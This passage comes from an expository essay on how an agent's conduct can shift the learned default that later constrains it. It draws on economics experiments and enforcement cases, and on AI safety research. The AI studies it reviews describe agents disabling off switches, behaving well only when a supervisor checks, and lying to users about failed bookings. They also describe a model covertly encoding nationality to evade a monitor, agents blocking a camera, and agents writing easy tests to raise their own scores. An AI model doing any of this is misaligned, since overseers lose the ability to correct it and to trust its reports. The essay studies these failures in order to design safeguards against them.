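|---|---|---|---|
| Group account, predicted | 32.7 | 54.9 | 67.8 |
| Group account, observed | 47.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| Responder's private account, predicted | 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Responder's private account, observed | 11.4 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
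| Proposals accepted | 88.6% | 77.1% | 79.1% |

With the same values of θ, the moving default raised the group amount by about 10 points, less than half of the predicted 22. Most of this shortfall arose because students with the fixed default contributed far more than selfish players would. Proposers also gave responders more private points than predicted, and the most common accepted proposals split the private points equally. Duffy and Kim attribute this to a concern for fairness, since responders usually rejected proposals that gave them no private points.

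The first round gives the clearest evidence of foresight, because every treatment then had the same default. Students who valued the group account more (θ = 40) put more into it when the amount would become the next default (p = 0.059), while those who valued it less (θ = 25) showed no significant difference. The theory predicts this pattern, because only students with the higher θ gain by raising the default immediately. But the result is only suggestive, and part of it could be habit, because the students had played earlier games under the same rule.

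### Refusing a change that both sides want

If an agreement becomes the default for later decisions, people may refuse a change that would suit them now. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, give the example of a recession in which conservatives and liberals might both want to increase public spending for a while. Conservatives may still vote against the increase because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending once the economy recovers.

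In one model, two parties choose between policies L and R in every period, and changing the current policy requires both votes. Circumstances vary, so each party sometimes prefers L and sometimes R. In one example, the first party strongly favours R on average and the second favours it very slightly. Their preferences differ 34 percent of the time. But when each period counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, they vote for different policies 77 percent of the time.

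The second party defends L even though it slightly prefers R on average, because the default matters only when the parties disagree, and whenever they do, the second party is the one that wants L. The effect reinforces itself because parties that expect more disagreement also expect the current policy to last longer, which gives each more reason to hold out for the policy it wants as the default. With a fixed default, each party would vote for the policy it currently prefers, and they would disagree 34 percent of the time.

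The published version, *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016), adds that parties with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. These results are theoretical. Duffy and Kim did find that responders rejected more proposals with the moving default, but probably for a different reason: they had a better fallback if they refused.

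### Targets that rise with performance

A baseline can also change without a vote, when current performance is used to set future targets. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes this practice as almost universal in economic planning. An enterprise that does well today earns a higher reward but faces a harder target tomorrow. It is therefore tempted to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

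Suppose a factory earns 1 for every unit it produces above its target, and each period the target moves halfway toward actual output. An extra unit today earns 1, then raises the next target by 0.5, the one after by 0.25, and so on. These increases add up to 1, so a manager who values future earnings as much as present ones gains nothing from the extra unit. If each period counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the net gain is about 0.18. A manager who finds it even slightly troublesome to produce the extra unit will probably not do so.

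Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment where firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The effects almost disappeared when workers and firms faced a competitive labour market, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. A worker who can move to another employer has less reason to fear a higher target. An AI agent usually can't take its record to another designer, so the results without competition are more relevant to it.

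### Paid to use less electricity than before

Some electricity markets pay large customers to use less power when it is scarce. The grid operator can't observe how much a customer would otherwise have used, so it estimates a baseline from the customer's past consumption and pays for the difference between that baseline and actual use.

The paper company Rumford ran a mill in Maine that used about 95 megawatts and normally generated nearly all of it on site. In 2007 the mill joined a programme that paid participants for cutting their grid use below a measured baseline. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford cut its own generation by 30 to 40 megawatts for the five days in which the operator measured its baseline, and bought the missing power from the grid at an extra cost of about $120,000. It then ran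 the mill as usual and collected payments for reductions it had never made.

The payments continued because the baseline stayed almost unchanged as long as the operator accepted Rumford's offers to reduce its use. Rumford made an offer every working day, nearly always at the minimum price, and the operator nearly always accepted. In just over six months, the company received $2.8 million, more than 20 times the $120,000 it had spent and had expected to recover within a week. Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. A second paper mill in the same programme, Lincoln, agreed to a $5 million penalty on similar terms, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016).

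Linde, an industrial gas company, repeatedly raised its baseline at a plant in Indiana. The local grid operator calculated baselines from the previous 45 days, normally leaving out days on which it had accepted an offer to reduce consumption. Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set its baseline for the following 38 days. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), the plant alternated between about a week of high use and about six weeks of lower use that Linde had already planned. From 2020, Linde also ran some equipment only to raise the baseline, and released the gases it produced into the air. Linde earned $48.5 million from the scheme between 2017 and 2022. It agreed to repay this amount and pay a further $10.5 million in penalties, accepting the facts without admitting or denying the violations.

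The rule that left out days with accepted offers guards against the ratchet effect, in which a customer that really cuts its consumption lowers its own baseline and earns less for the next cut. But it also let the firms choose which days counted. If the formula had averaged all 45 days, Linde's week of high use would have raised the baseline by only 7/45 of the increase, or about 16 percent.

Enforcement cases show that some firms will pay to worsen their own record when the later gain is large enough, and will plan around the exact formula. We can't tell from these cases how common this behaviour is, since they include only firms that regulators caught.

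A related problem arose with carbon credits for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste when making a refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, plants could earn credits by destroying the gas instead of releasing it. A plant could therefore earn more credits by producing more waste gas, unless the rules capped the amount that qualified. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn credits. The baseline rose along with current output, so these plants didn't need a costly first period to raise it.

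### How far the comparison extends to an AI agent

Under the unanimity rule, every plausible model has a veto, but no bargaining takes place. If the agent tests one action at a time, the result depends only on each action's immediate expected utility. That test has no equivalent of a veto player who accepts a loss to get a better default, or of a legislator who refuses a gain to protect one.

The resemblance is closer if the agent tests whole plans, because the test then includes later periods. Suppose the default is 3 on the line from earlier, where the ideals are normally 3 under model A and 7 under model B. For one period, an emergency makes 5 one unit better than 3 under both models. A test of single actions permits the move to 5. If 5 then becomes the default, the agent can't return to 3, because 3 is worse under B. Over the next nine periods it loses 18 units under A, after gaining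 1 during the emergency.

A test of whole plans against the original default would reject that course, but would permit a plan to go to 5 and return after the emergency. Dziuda and Loeper's legislators can't commit to such a plan because they can't bind their later votes, so they may refuse even a temporary change.

A single agent also has no rivals. In Nunnari's model, the veto player accepts a cut so that it can buy another member's vote for less, and Duffy and Kim's proposers raise the default in case they lose the right to propose. An agent that expects its designers to change its priorities has a similar reason to fix its default early. An agent with stable priorities has no such reason, so the committee experiments are poor evidence of what it would do.

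The electricity firms are a better match because each faced a formula that turned its record into a baseline, and each accepted a cost at the start to gain later payments. But the baseline determined how much the operator paid them, not what they were allowed to do, so these cases are closer to side-effect penalties than to permitted sets. Also, nothing screened the firms' conduct while the operator was measuring their baselines, whereas the unanimity rule would block a costly first step like theirs.

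Linde's plan also depended on knowing about the 45-day window. To do the same, an agent would have to know or discover how its past conduct sets its default.

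## Which learning algorithms act on the incentive

Linde could read the grid operator's formula and plan around it, but most learning algorithms don't start with such a plan. They try actions, and training makes the ones that score well more common. If an action's score leaves out what happens later, training never credits a low-scoring first step with the gains that follow. An agent may therefore gain from shifting its default and still never learn to do it.

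Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define three terms for how an incentive relates to a learner's behaviour. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would adopt that behaviour more often than chance. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or data, or because another strategy performs better.

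On the line with ideals of 3 and 7, the detour through −4 makes up for its extra loss after about 11 periods, so over 100 periods there is a clear incentive to take it. But a myopic learner trains only on each period's own loss, which is much higher at −4 than just below 6, so the incentive stays hidden from it. The learner could still end up at −4 by accident, because hiding the incentive doesn't prevent it from going there.

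### Two tests of myopic learners

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can do better later by doing worse now. A learner passes if it does not make this trade.

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guesses are zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner guessed above 0.5 for y₂ on the previous step, in which case y₁ is exactly zero. The learner can therefore make the next y₁ easy to predict by guessing badly about y₂.

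Suppose σ² is 1. Honest guesses give an expected squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ adds about 0.25 to one error and removes 1 from the other, for a total of about 1.25. But the benefit comes one step later. At any single step, moving the guess for y₂ toward zero lowers the expected loss, so ordinary gradient descent moves it that way.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward.

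| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more now and 1 less at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating is the better choice for any agent that gives the next step more than half the weight of the present one. Krueger and colleagues gave the next step no weight, so the agent passes by defecting. An agent that cooperates gives up reward now to improve its own later position, just as an agent does when it takes the detour through −4.

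The ordinary algorithms passed both tests. Gradient descent almost never distorted its guess for y₂, and REINFORCE, a standard method that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost never learned to cooperate.

### Selecting among learners

The researchers then added an outer training loop, population-based training, without changing the losses or rewards. Developers use this method to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and slightly changes every learner's settings.

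With large populations, learners now often failed both tests. In the dilemma, the researchers tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and saw more failures with larger populations and shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it. In the prediction test, a learner whose guess for y₂ happens to be above 0.5 soon has a lower loss than the others. The outer loop spreads that guess while gradient descent pulls it back toward zero.

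This is partly because the outer loop works over a longer period than the learners do. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the last T steps, agents cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, because an agent's latest score also depends on what it did one step earlier. Suppose one of five cooperating agents switches to defection. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. Two steps after the switch, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

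A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to count only the present reward and to act at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it failed, learning to cooperate most of the time. An occasional defection after repeated cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once the agent starts defecting regularly, it earns −1/2 a step and the estimate falls again. In the failed runs, the two estimates stayed close together, at around −0.07.

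These failures occurred only when the researchers started the agent with an artificial memory of receiving a reward of −1/2 for defecting and set its previous action to "cooperate". The cooperation then persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a small neural network chose the top article for a user and tried to predict what they would click. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and the others less likely. The network could become more accurate either by learning what users wanted or by changing which users visited and what interested them.

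The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. The outer loop raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

The researchers built some change in users into the simulation, so it occurred in both conditions. The evidence for an incentive is that learners under the outer loop changed their users more than other learners with the same accuracy, but this happened only when accuracy was above 60 percent. Below that, they changed their users less. A test on a weak learner could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger one would act on. The result also held only when the simulated audience started out fairly mixed and its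 membership changed faster than its interests. Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment, largely worked as a remedy in the two tests but not in this simulation.

A developer could unintentionally create the same problem with learned defaults. Suppose model B is right, and the developer trains many myopic agents, then keeps those with the lowest current loss after ten periods. Most are just below 6, with a current loss of 1. A few happened to explore at −4 in the first period, which let them move to 7, so their current loss is zero. By keeping these few, the developer selects for a detour that their training didn't reward, even though their total loss is 11 and the others' is about 10.

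### When a rule replaces the agent's choice

An algorithm that looks ahead can also fail to detect an incentive. A default sometimes replaces the action an agent would have taken. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that some algorithms learn as if these replacements never happened, while others take them into account.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a coast road or an inland road. The coast road has a shortcut worth 10 points and a main route worth 2. The main route is the robot's default, and nine times in ten a safety rule replaces the shortcut with it. The inland road is always worth 5. The robot can also give up 1 point beforehand to shift its default, after which the rule always permits the shortcut.

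| Algorithm | Coast road, default unchanged | Inland road | Shift the default, then coast road | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 5 | 9 | Leave the default alone |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 5 | 9 | Leave the default alone |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2.8 | 5 | 9 | Shift the default |
| Evolution strategies | 2.8 | 5 | 9 | Shift the default |

Q-learning credits each reward to the action the robot took, so it learns a value of 10 for the shortcut. It also values the coast road at 10, because it uses the value of the best action available there. The robot will average only 2.8 in practice, but the algorithm never uses that figure, so it gives the robot no incentive to give up any reward to change the default.

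Sarsa, a related algorithm, values a road by the next action instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt point out that "the next action" is ambiguous when a rule can intervene. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the agent chose and reaches the same answer as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that happened, so it values the coast road at 2.8 and learns to shift the default. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they also learn to shift the default.

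Whether the robot learns to shift the default depends as much on what the designer records as on the algorithm. If the log shows the action the robot chose rather than the one carried out, Q-learning estimates that "shortcut" earns 2.8 on average. It then treats the rule as part of the environment and learns to shift the default too.

Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms on two small grids. On one grid, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. On the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replaced its own. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores the replacement of the agent's actions gives the agent no incentive to resist a supervisor or to avoid damaging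 itself.

In a third test, the agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and whether to complete it honestly or exploit a flaw for 1 extra point. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first checked what it would do in the simulation and aborted the real task if it would cheat there.

| Algorithm | Task it chose | In the simulation | In the real task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Real | Cheats | Tries to cheat, and the supervisor aborts |
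| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Would cheat |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Behaves honestly | Cheats |

Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its runs. Empirical Sarsa avoided the supervisor by choosing the simulation, where it earned 1 point instead of the 2 available for honest work on the real task. Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well whenever the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt prefer the agents that the supervisor caught, because those agents' failures made the flaw in the reward obvious.

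The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent carries out every action repeatedly in every situation. A strict unanimity rule breaks this assumption, because the agent never carries out a forbidden action. Q-learning would then keep its initial estimate of that action. If the estimate was high, it would keep choosing the action, and the default would keep replacing it. If the estimate was low, it would treat the action as worthless, and its estimates would again show no benefit from changing the default.

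### Language models that learn from users

These systems were small. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number, and Langlois and Everitt's agents moved around tiny grids. Experiments since 2024 have used language models, which are much larger, but most are about the related incentive to influence the people whose feedback trains the model.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users, who couldn't see the failure, that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit and rewarded the model for supporting it, and the model learned to encourage the habit. When only 2 percent of users gave such ratings,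 it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else normally. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

The obvious precautions helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often barely changed. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

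The conversations in these experiments contained only one or two replies from the model, so a learner doesn't need a long horizon to influence its users. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Carroll and colleagues explain that shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, such as turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But it can encourage influence that is rewarded at once and does harm later. For example, a myopic recommender keeps choosing clickbait because it gets clicks now, while one with a longer horizon would stop because clickbait makes readers trust the service less over time.

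One of Williams and colleagues' settings comes closer to shifting a default. A user asks whether to try something harmful, makes a choice, and then continues the conversation. The researchers made the harmful choice lead to a good experience, which could raise the user's later ratings. The model learned to omit the drawbacks from its advice, and many more users made the harmful choice. An early action thus changed the standard that applied to later ones. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

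*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers were correct. Training on correctness made answers more accurate but raised approval from human evaluators only slightly, or lowered it. The paper concludes that the imperfect reward had taught the model to persuade evaluators when it was wrong.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across five measures. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for one model but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for the other. Human participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

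Meta ran the largest test with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model partly to attract "Love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, a low weight on this goal raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7 percent, and a higher weight raised it by 28 percent. The model became more cheerful, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the weight was too high, the model began to add "Bye! Sending Love!" to its replies, probably because people often leave a "Love" reaction when they end a conversation. The trial shows that a model can learn to prompt approval, but it doesn't show that the model changed what users would approve of later.

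OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it three days after release. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. By Carroll and colleagues' argument, this change should discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it could also give the model an incentive to change what satisfies them.

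### An agent that sets its own test

The language-model experiment most like shifting a default is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, not for covering the task thoroughly, so the model could make the second step easier by writing correct but undemanding tests.

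When a model writes tests and then code, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the tests with the reward that the code earns later. Models trained this way learned to write easy tests, and they scored well on their own tests but badly on a separate, more demanding set. Farquhar and colleagues also trained models on the same rewards but credited each step only with its own reward. These models scored lower on their own tests and higher on the demanding set. The researchers trained ten models with each method. Both kinds tried easy tests during training, so the results differed because of what training reinforced.

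The same pattern appeared in a grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected the block going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learned to obstruct the camera and push in a second block for another reward. It pushed in only one block, as intended, when it had a horizon of one step and an overseer's approval to guide it.

Both results agree with Krueger and colleagues' finding that simple myopic learners usually pass. They also have the same weakness, since a developer who picked the training run with the best score on its own tests would be selecting for easy tests. Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that it removes only the reward for multi-step schemes, which a model could still pursue because of a character it acquired in other training. The programming experiment was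 also artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer to give it something to learn.

None of the works cited here tests whether an agent will shift its own learned default under a unanimity rule. In the programming task, the model set the standard for its later score, but that standard never determined which actions the model could take. Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability is close to a unanimity rule, but its default is fixed, and they apply it only to toy examples. A direct experiment could train two groups of agents under the same rule and let only one group's conduct update its default. If only that group learned to accept early losses that widened the set of actions it was permitted to take, the incentive would be the cause rather than drift.

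## Designs that keep conduct from moving the default

An agent has an incentive to shift its default when its conduct affects the default, the default affects its later options or scores, and those affect something the agent values. A designer can remove the incentive by breaking any of these three links. Even without the incentive, an agent can still shift its default by accident, which some of the designs below don't prevent.

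### Learning only from people the agent hasn't influenced

The simplest way to keep an agent's conduct from changing its default is to learn the default once, before the agent acts, and never update it. This stops both drift and deliberate shifting. The disadvantage is that the default becomes outdated as the world changes.

Suppose actions are points on a line, the ideal action is 3 under model A and 7 under model B, and the default is 0. If everything then shifts ten units to the right, the ideals become 13 and 17. People who kept up with the change would choose a default of 10, which permits every action strictly between 10 and 16. A default frozen at 0 permits everything between 0 and 26. An outdated default therefore restrains the agent less, provided the agent's models reflect the change. If they don't, the agent acts as before.

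A designer can keep the default current by relearning it from people the agent has never affected. Medical statisticians have worked out how to do this for risk scores, which have the same problem. For example, the ASPRE score estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, and the aspirin prevents some cases. If the developers later refit the score to all the patients, the women with high scores will look safer than they would have been without treatment, and the new score will underestimate their risk.

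*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a random group of patients who receive no score. Doctors treat these patients as they would if the score didn't exist, and the developers refit the score to this group alone. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't substitute for this group, because the score influenced which patients went untreated.

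The group has to be large enough to produce a good score, but everyone in it goes without one. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, the expected harm is 1 for a patient without a score, and it is 0.5 + 20/n for a patient whose score the developers fitted to n people. The total harm is then

n + (0.5 + 20/n)(10,000 − n).

This is lowest, at about 5,612, when the holdout group has 632 people. It would be 7,030 with a group of 100 and 7,520 with a group of 5,000.

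Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that if the true risks keep changing and the error of a score fitted to n patients shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total loss under the holdout method can grow as slowly as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients in the population. The loss from never updating, or from refitting to everyone, grows at least in proportion to N. With a thousand times as many patients, the loss under the holdout method can rise by as little as about a hundredfold, while the loss under either alternative rises at least a thousandfold. Ignoring constants, a population of a million would need about 100 updates, each with a holdout group of 100, so only 1 percent of patients would go without a score.

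The equivalent for a learned default is to reserve some of the work for people who never deal with the agent. A delivery firm could keep certain routes for human drivers and relearn its default only from them. The separation can fail if the drivers pick up habits from the automated vans they meet. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which doctors learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without scores. They suggest giving the two groups of patients different doctors.

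The ethical objection is that the held-out people lose a benefit so that others can have a better one. The paper argues that the alternatives give everyone a worse score. This argument is persuasive for tooth decay, but much less so where going without the score could kill someone.

### Testing against the original default as well

A designer who wants the default to keep updating from the agent's own conduct can have the agent test each plan against the current default and again against the original. The table shows where an agent with an original default of 0 may go and stay under each test.

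| Current default | Better than the current default | Better than the original default | Better than both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (−4, 10) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| 1 | (1, 5) | (0, 6) | (1, 5) |
| 5 | empty | (0, 6) | empty |
| 10 | (4, 10) | (0, 6) | (4, 6) |

An agent that wants to be at 7 gains nothing by getting its default to −4 or 10, because 7 still fails the comparison with 0. Every plan has to pass the original test, so no shift can give the agent an option it didn't have at the start. But a shift can take options away. An agent that expects a correction tomorrow can settle just below 6 today, so that 3 will be out of reach.

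Dropping the comparison with the current default would prevent this, but it would also let the agent undo its improvements. It could go from 2 back to 0.5, which is worse under both models. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In its simulation, a manufacturer keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program, and a regulator judges each update on sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

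In one simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but 20 in a row would lower both measures by 12.5 points. When a regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell well below where they had started, a problem drug regulators call bio-creep. Comparing each update with *every* version approved so far kept the decline under control.

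In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The regulator that compared proposals only with the original version did worst, because by then the program was so much better than the original that even a large decline passed the test. The regulator that compared them only with the latest version did best, partly because it used a less strict statistical test than the policies designed to control errors.

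These results support using both comparisons, but the simulations assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the statistical protection against creep depends on this assumption.

The double test can also block changes that people want. Suppose the household in the running example talks things over and everyone now chooses 7. The designer relearns the default from them, but model A is still plausible and ranks 7 below 0, so 7 fails the test against the original default. No other plan passes either, because nothing is better than 7 under both models. The designer has to decide in advance what the agent does in this case. If it falls back on the original default, it returns to 0, which nobody in the household chooses any more. If it falls back on the current default, an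 agent that has found some way to make 7 its default can stay there.

### Learning what a fixed policy would have taught

Armstrong and colleagues also prevent the agent's conduct from changing the default, as a frozen default does, but let the agent go on learning. In their example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function, but an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the function itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

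To apply this to a default, the designer chooses a fixed policy π₀ in advance. In each possible environment μ, that policy would lead to certain histories h, and each history would teach the agent some default d. So

P(d | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(d | h),

where the sum runs over complete histories. The agent's actual conduct doesn't appear on the right-hand side. It can only help the agent to find out which environment it is in, so the default is uninfluenceable.

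In the small grid where an agent asks its parents about a career, the fixed policy was to walk straight to the mother. The agent's goal was therefore whatever she would say, whether or not it asked her. The table shows the expected reward, under that goal, of the best policy each agent learned, with 1,000 training runs in each case.

| What the parents say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
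|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Random, but they always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It estimated that it was earning 5.2, but in half the cases the mother would have given a different answer. The counterfactual agent took the longer walk to the mother.

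The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. If the father had been the better judge, the same construction would have committed the agent to the wrong parent's answer. A designer who picks π₀ decides whose demonstrations count before seeing any of them.

The counterfactual question is also unusually easy to answer in the grid, because the agent can find out what the mother would have said by asking her. A household robot would have to estimate what the family would have demonstrated over several years if the robot had done nothing. It can't observe this once it has acted, so the default is only as good as the robot's model of the family. Similar households without a robot would provide some evidence, which is another use for a holdout group.

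### Removing the agent's reason to care

The next group of designs lets the default move but stops the agent from counting what it would gain by moving it. The simplest is myopic training, which usually works unless an outer training loop restores the incentive.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that lets the agent plan ahead. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed without the agent's influence. If the default is the delicate part, an agent at 0 calculates that it will still be limited to (0, 6) after a period at −4, so it expects the detour to lose an extra 10 and gain nothing.

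Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short way. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person stayed on the path goes the long way, but it still responds to where the person really is. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Similarly, an agent with a path-specific objective would use a loose default if it had one, but wouldn't try to create one.

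To calculate the score, the designer has to specify how the delicate part would have developed. The researchers suggest simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how the part normally changes, or assuming it stays as it is. They tried all three in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, with users' interests as the delicate part. Each version reduced how much those interests changed without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to training time.

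None of them stopped the change. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations shifted their interests somewhat, and accurate ones shifted them faster. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A last-action default is about as unstable as possible, because everything the agent does becomes the default. A path-specific objective would stop the agent from going to −4 on purpose, but an agent that slipped to −4 would still be free to go to 7. The method also needs a good simulation or strong assumptions, because experiments alone usually can't identify these effects over more than one step.

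In MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, foresight comes from an overseer. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind train the agent on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens afterwards changes the credit for that action. They prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a bad action look wise.

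In a test of MONA with loan applications, a language model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text whether to grant the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to secretly signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

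The hidden code reappeared when the researchers based approval on results. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's score as the approval, and the original model learned to send signals to the copy. An overseer who approves an action because the agent did well afterwards would similarly restore the incentive to shift a default.

The quality of the approval also matters. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) compared methods on the task in which an agent can block a camera to collect a second reward.

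| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval learned from examples | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from results Google DeepMind released, and the third is the best of Heath's own short runs. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

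MONA gives up strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the overseer approves of each action according to how well a human expert would do from there, the trained agent scores at least as well as the expert. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct by other means.

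### Moving learners between environments

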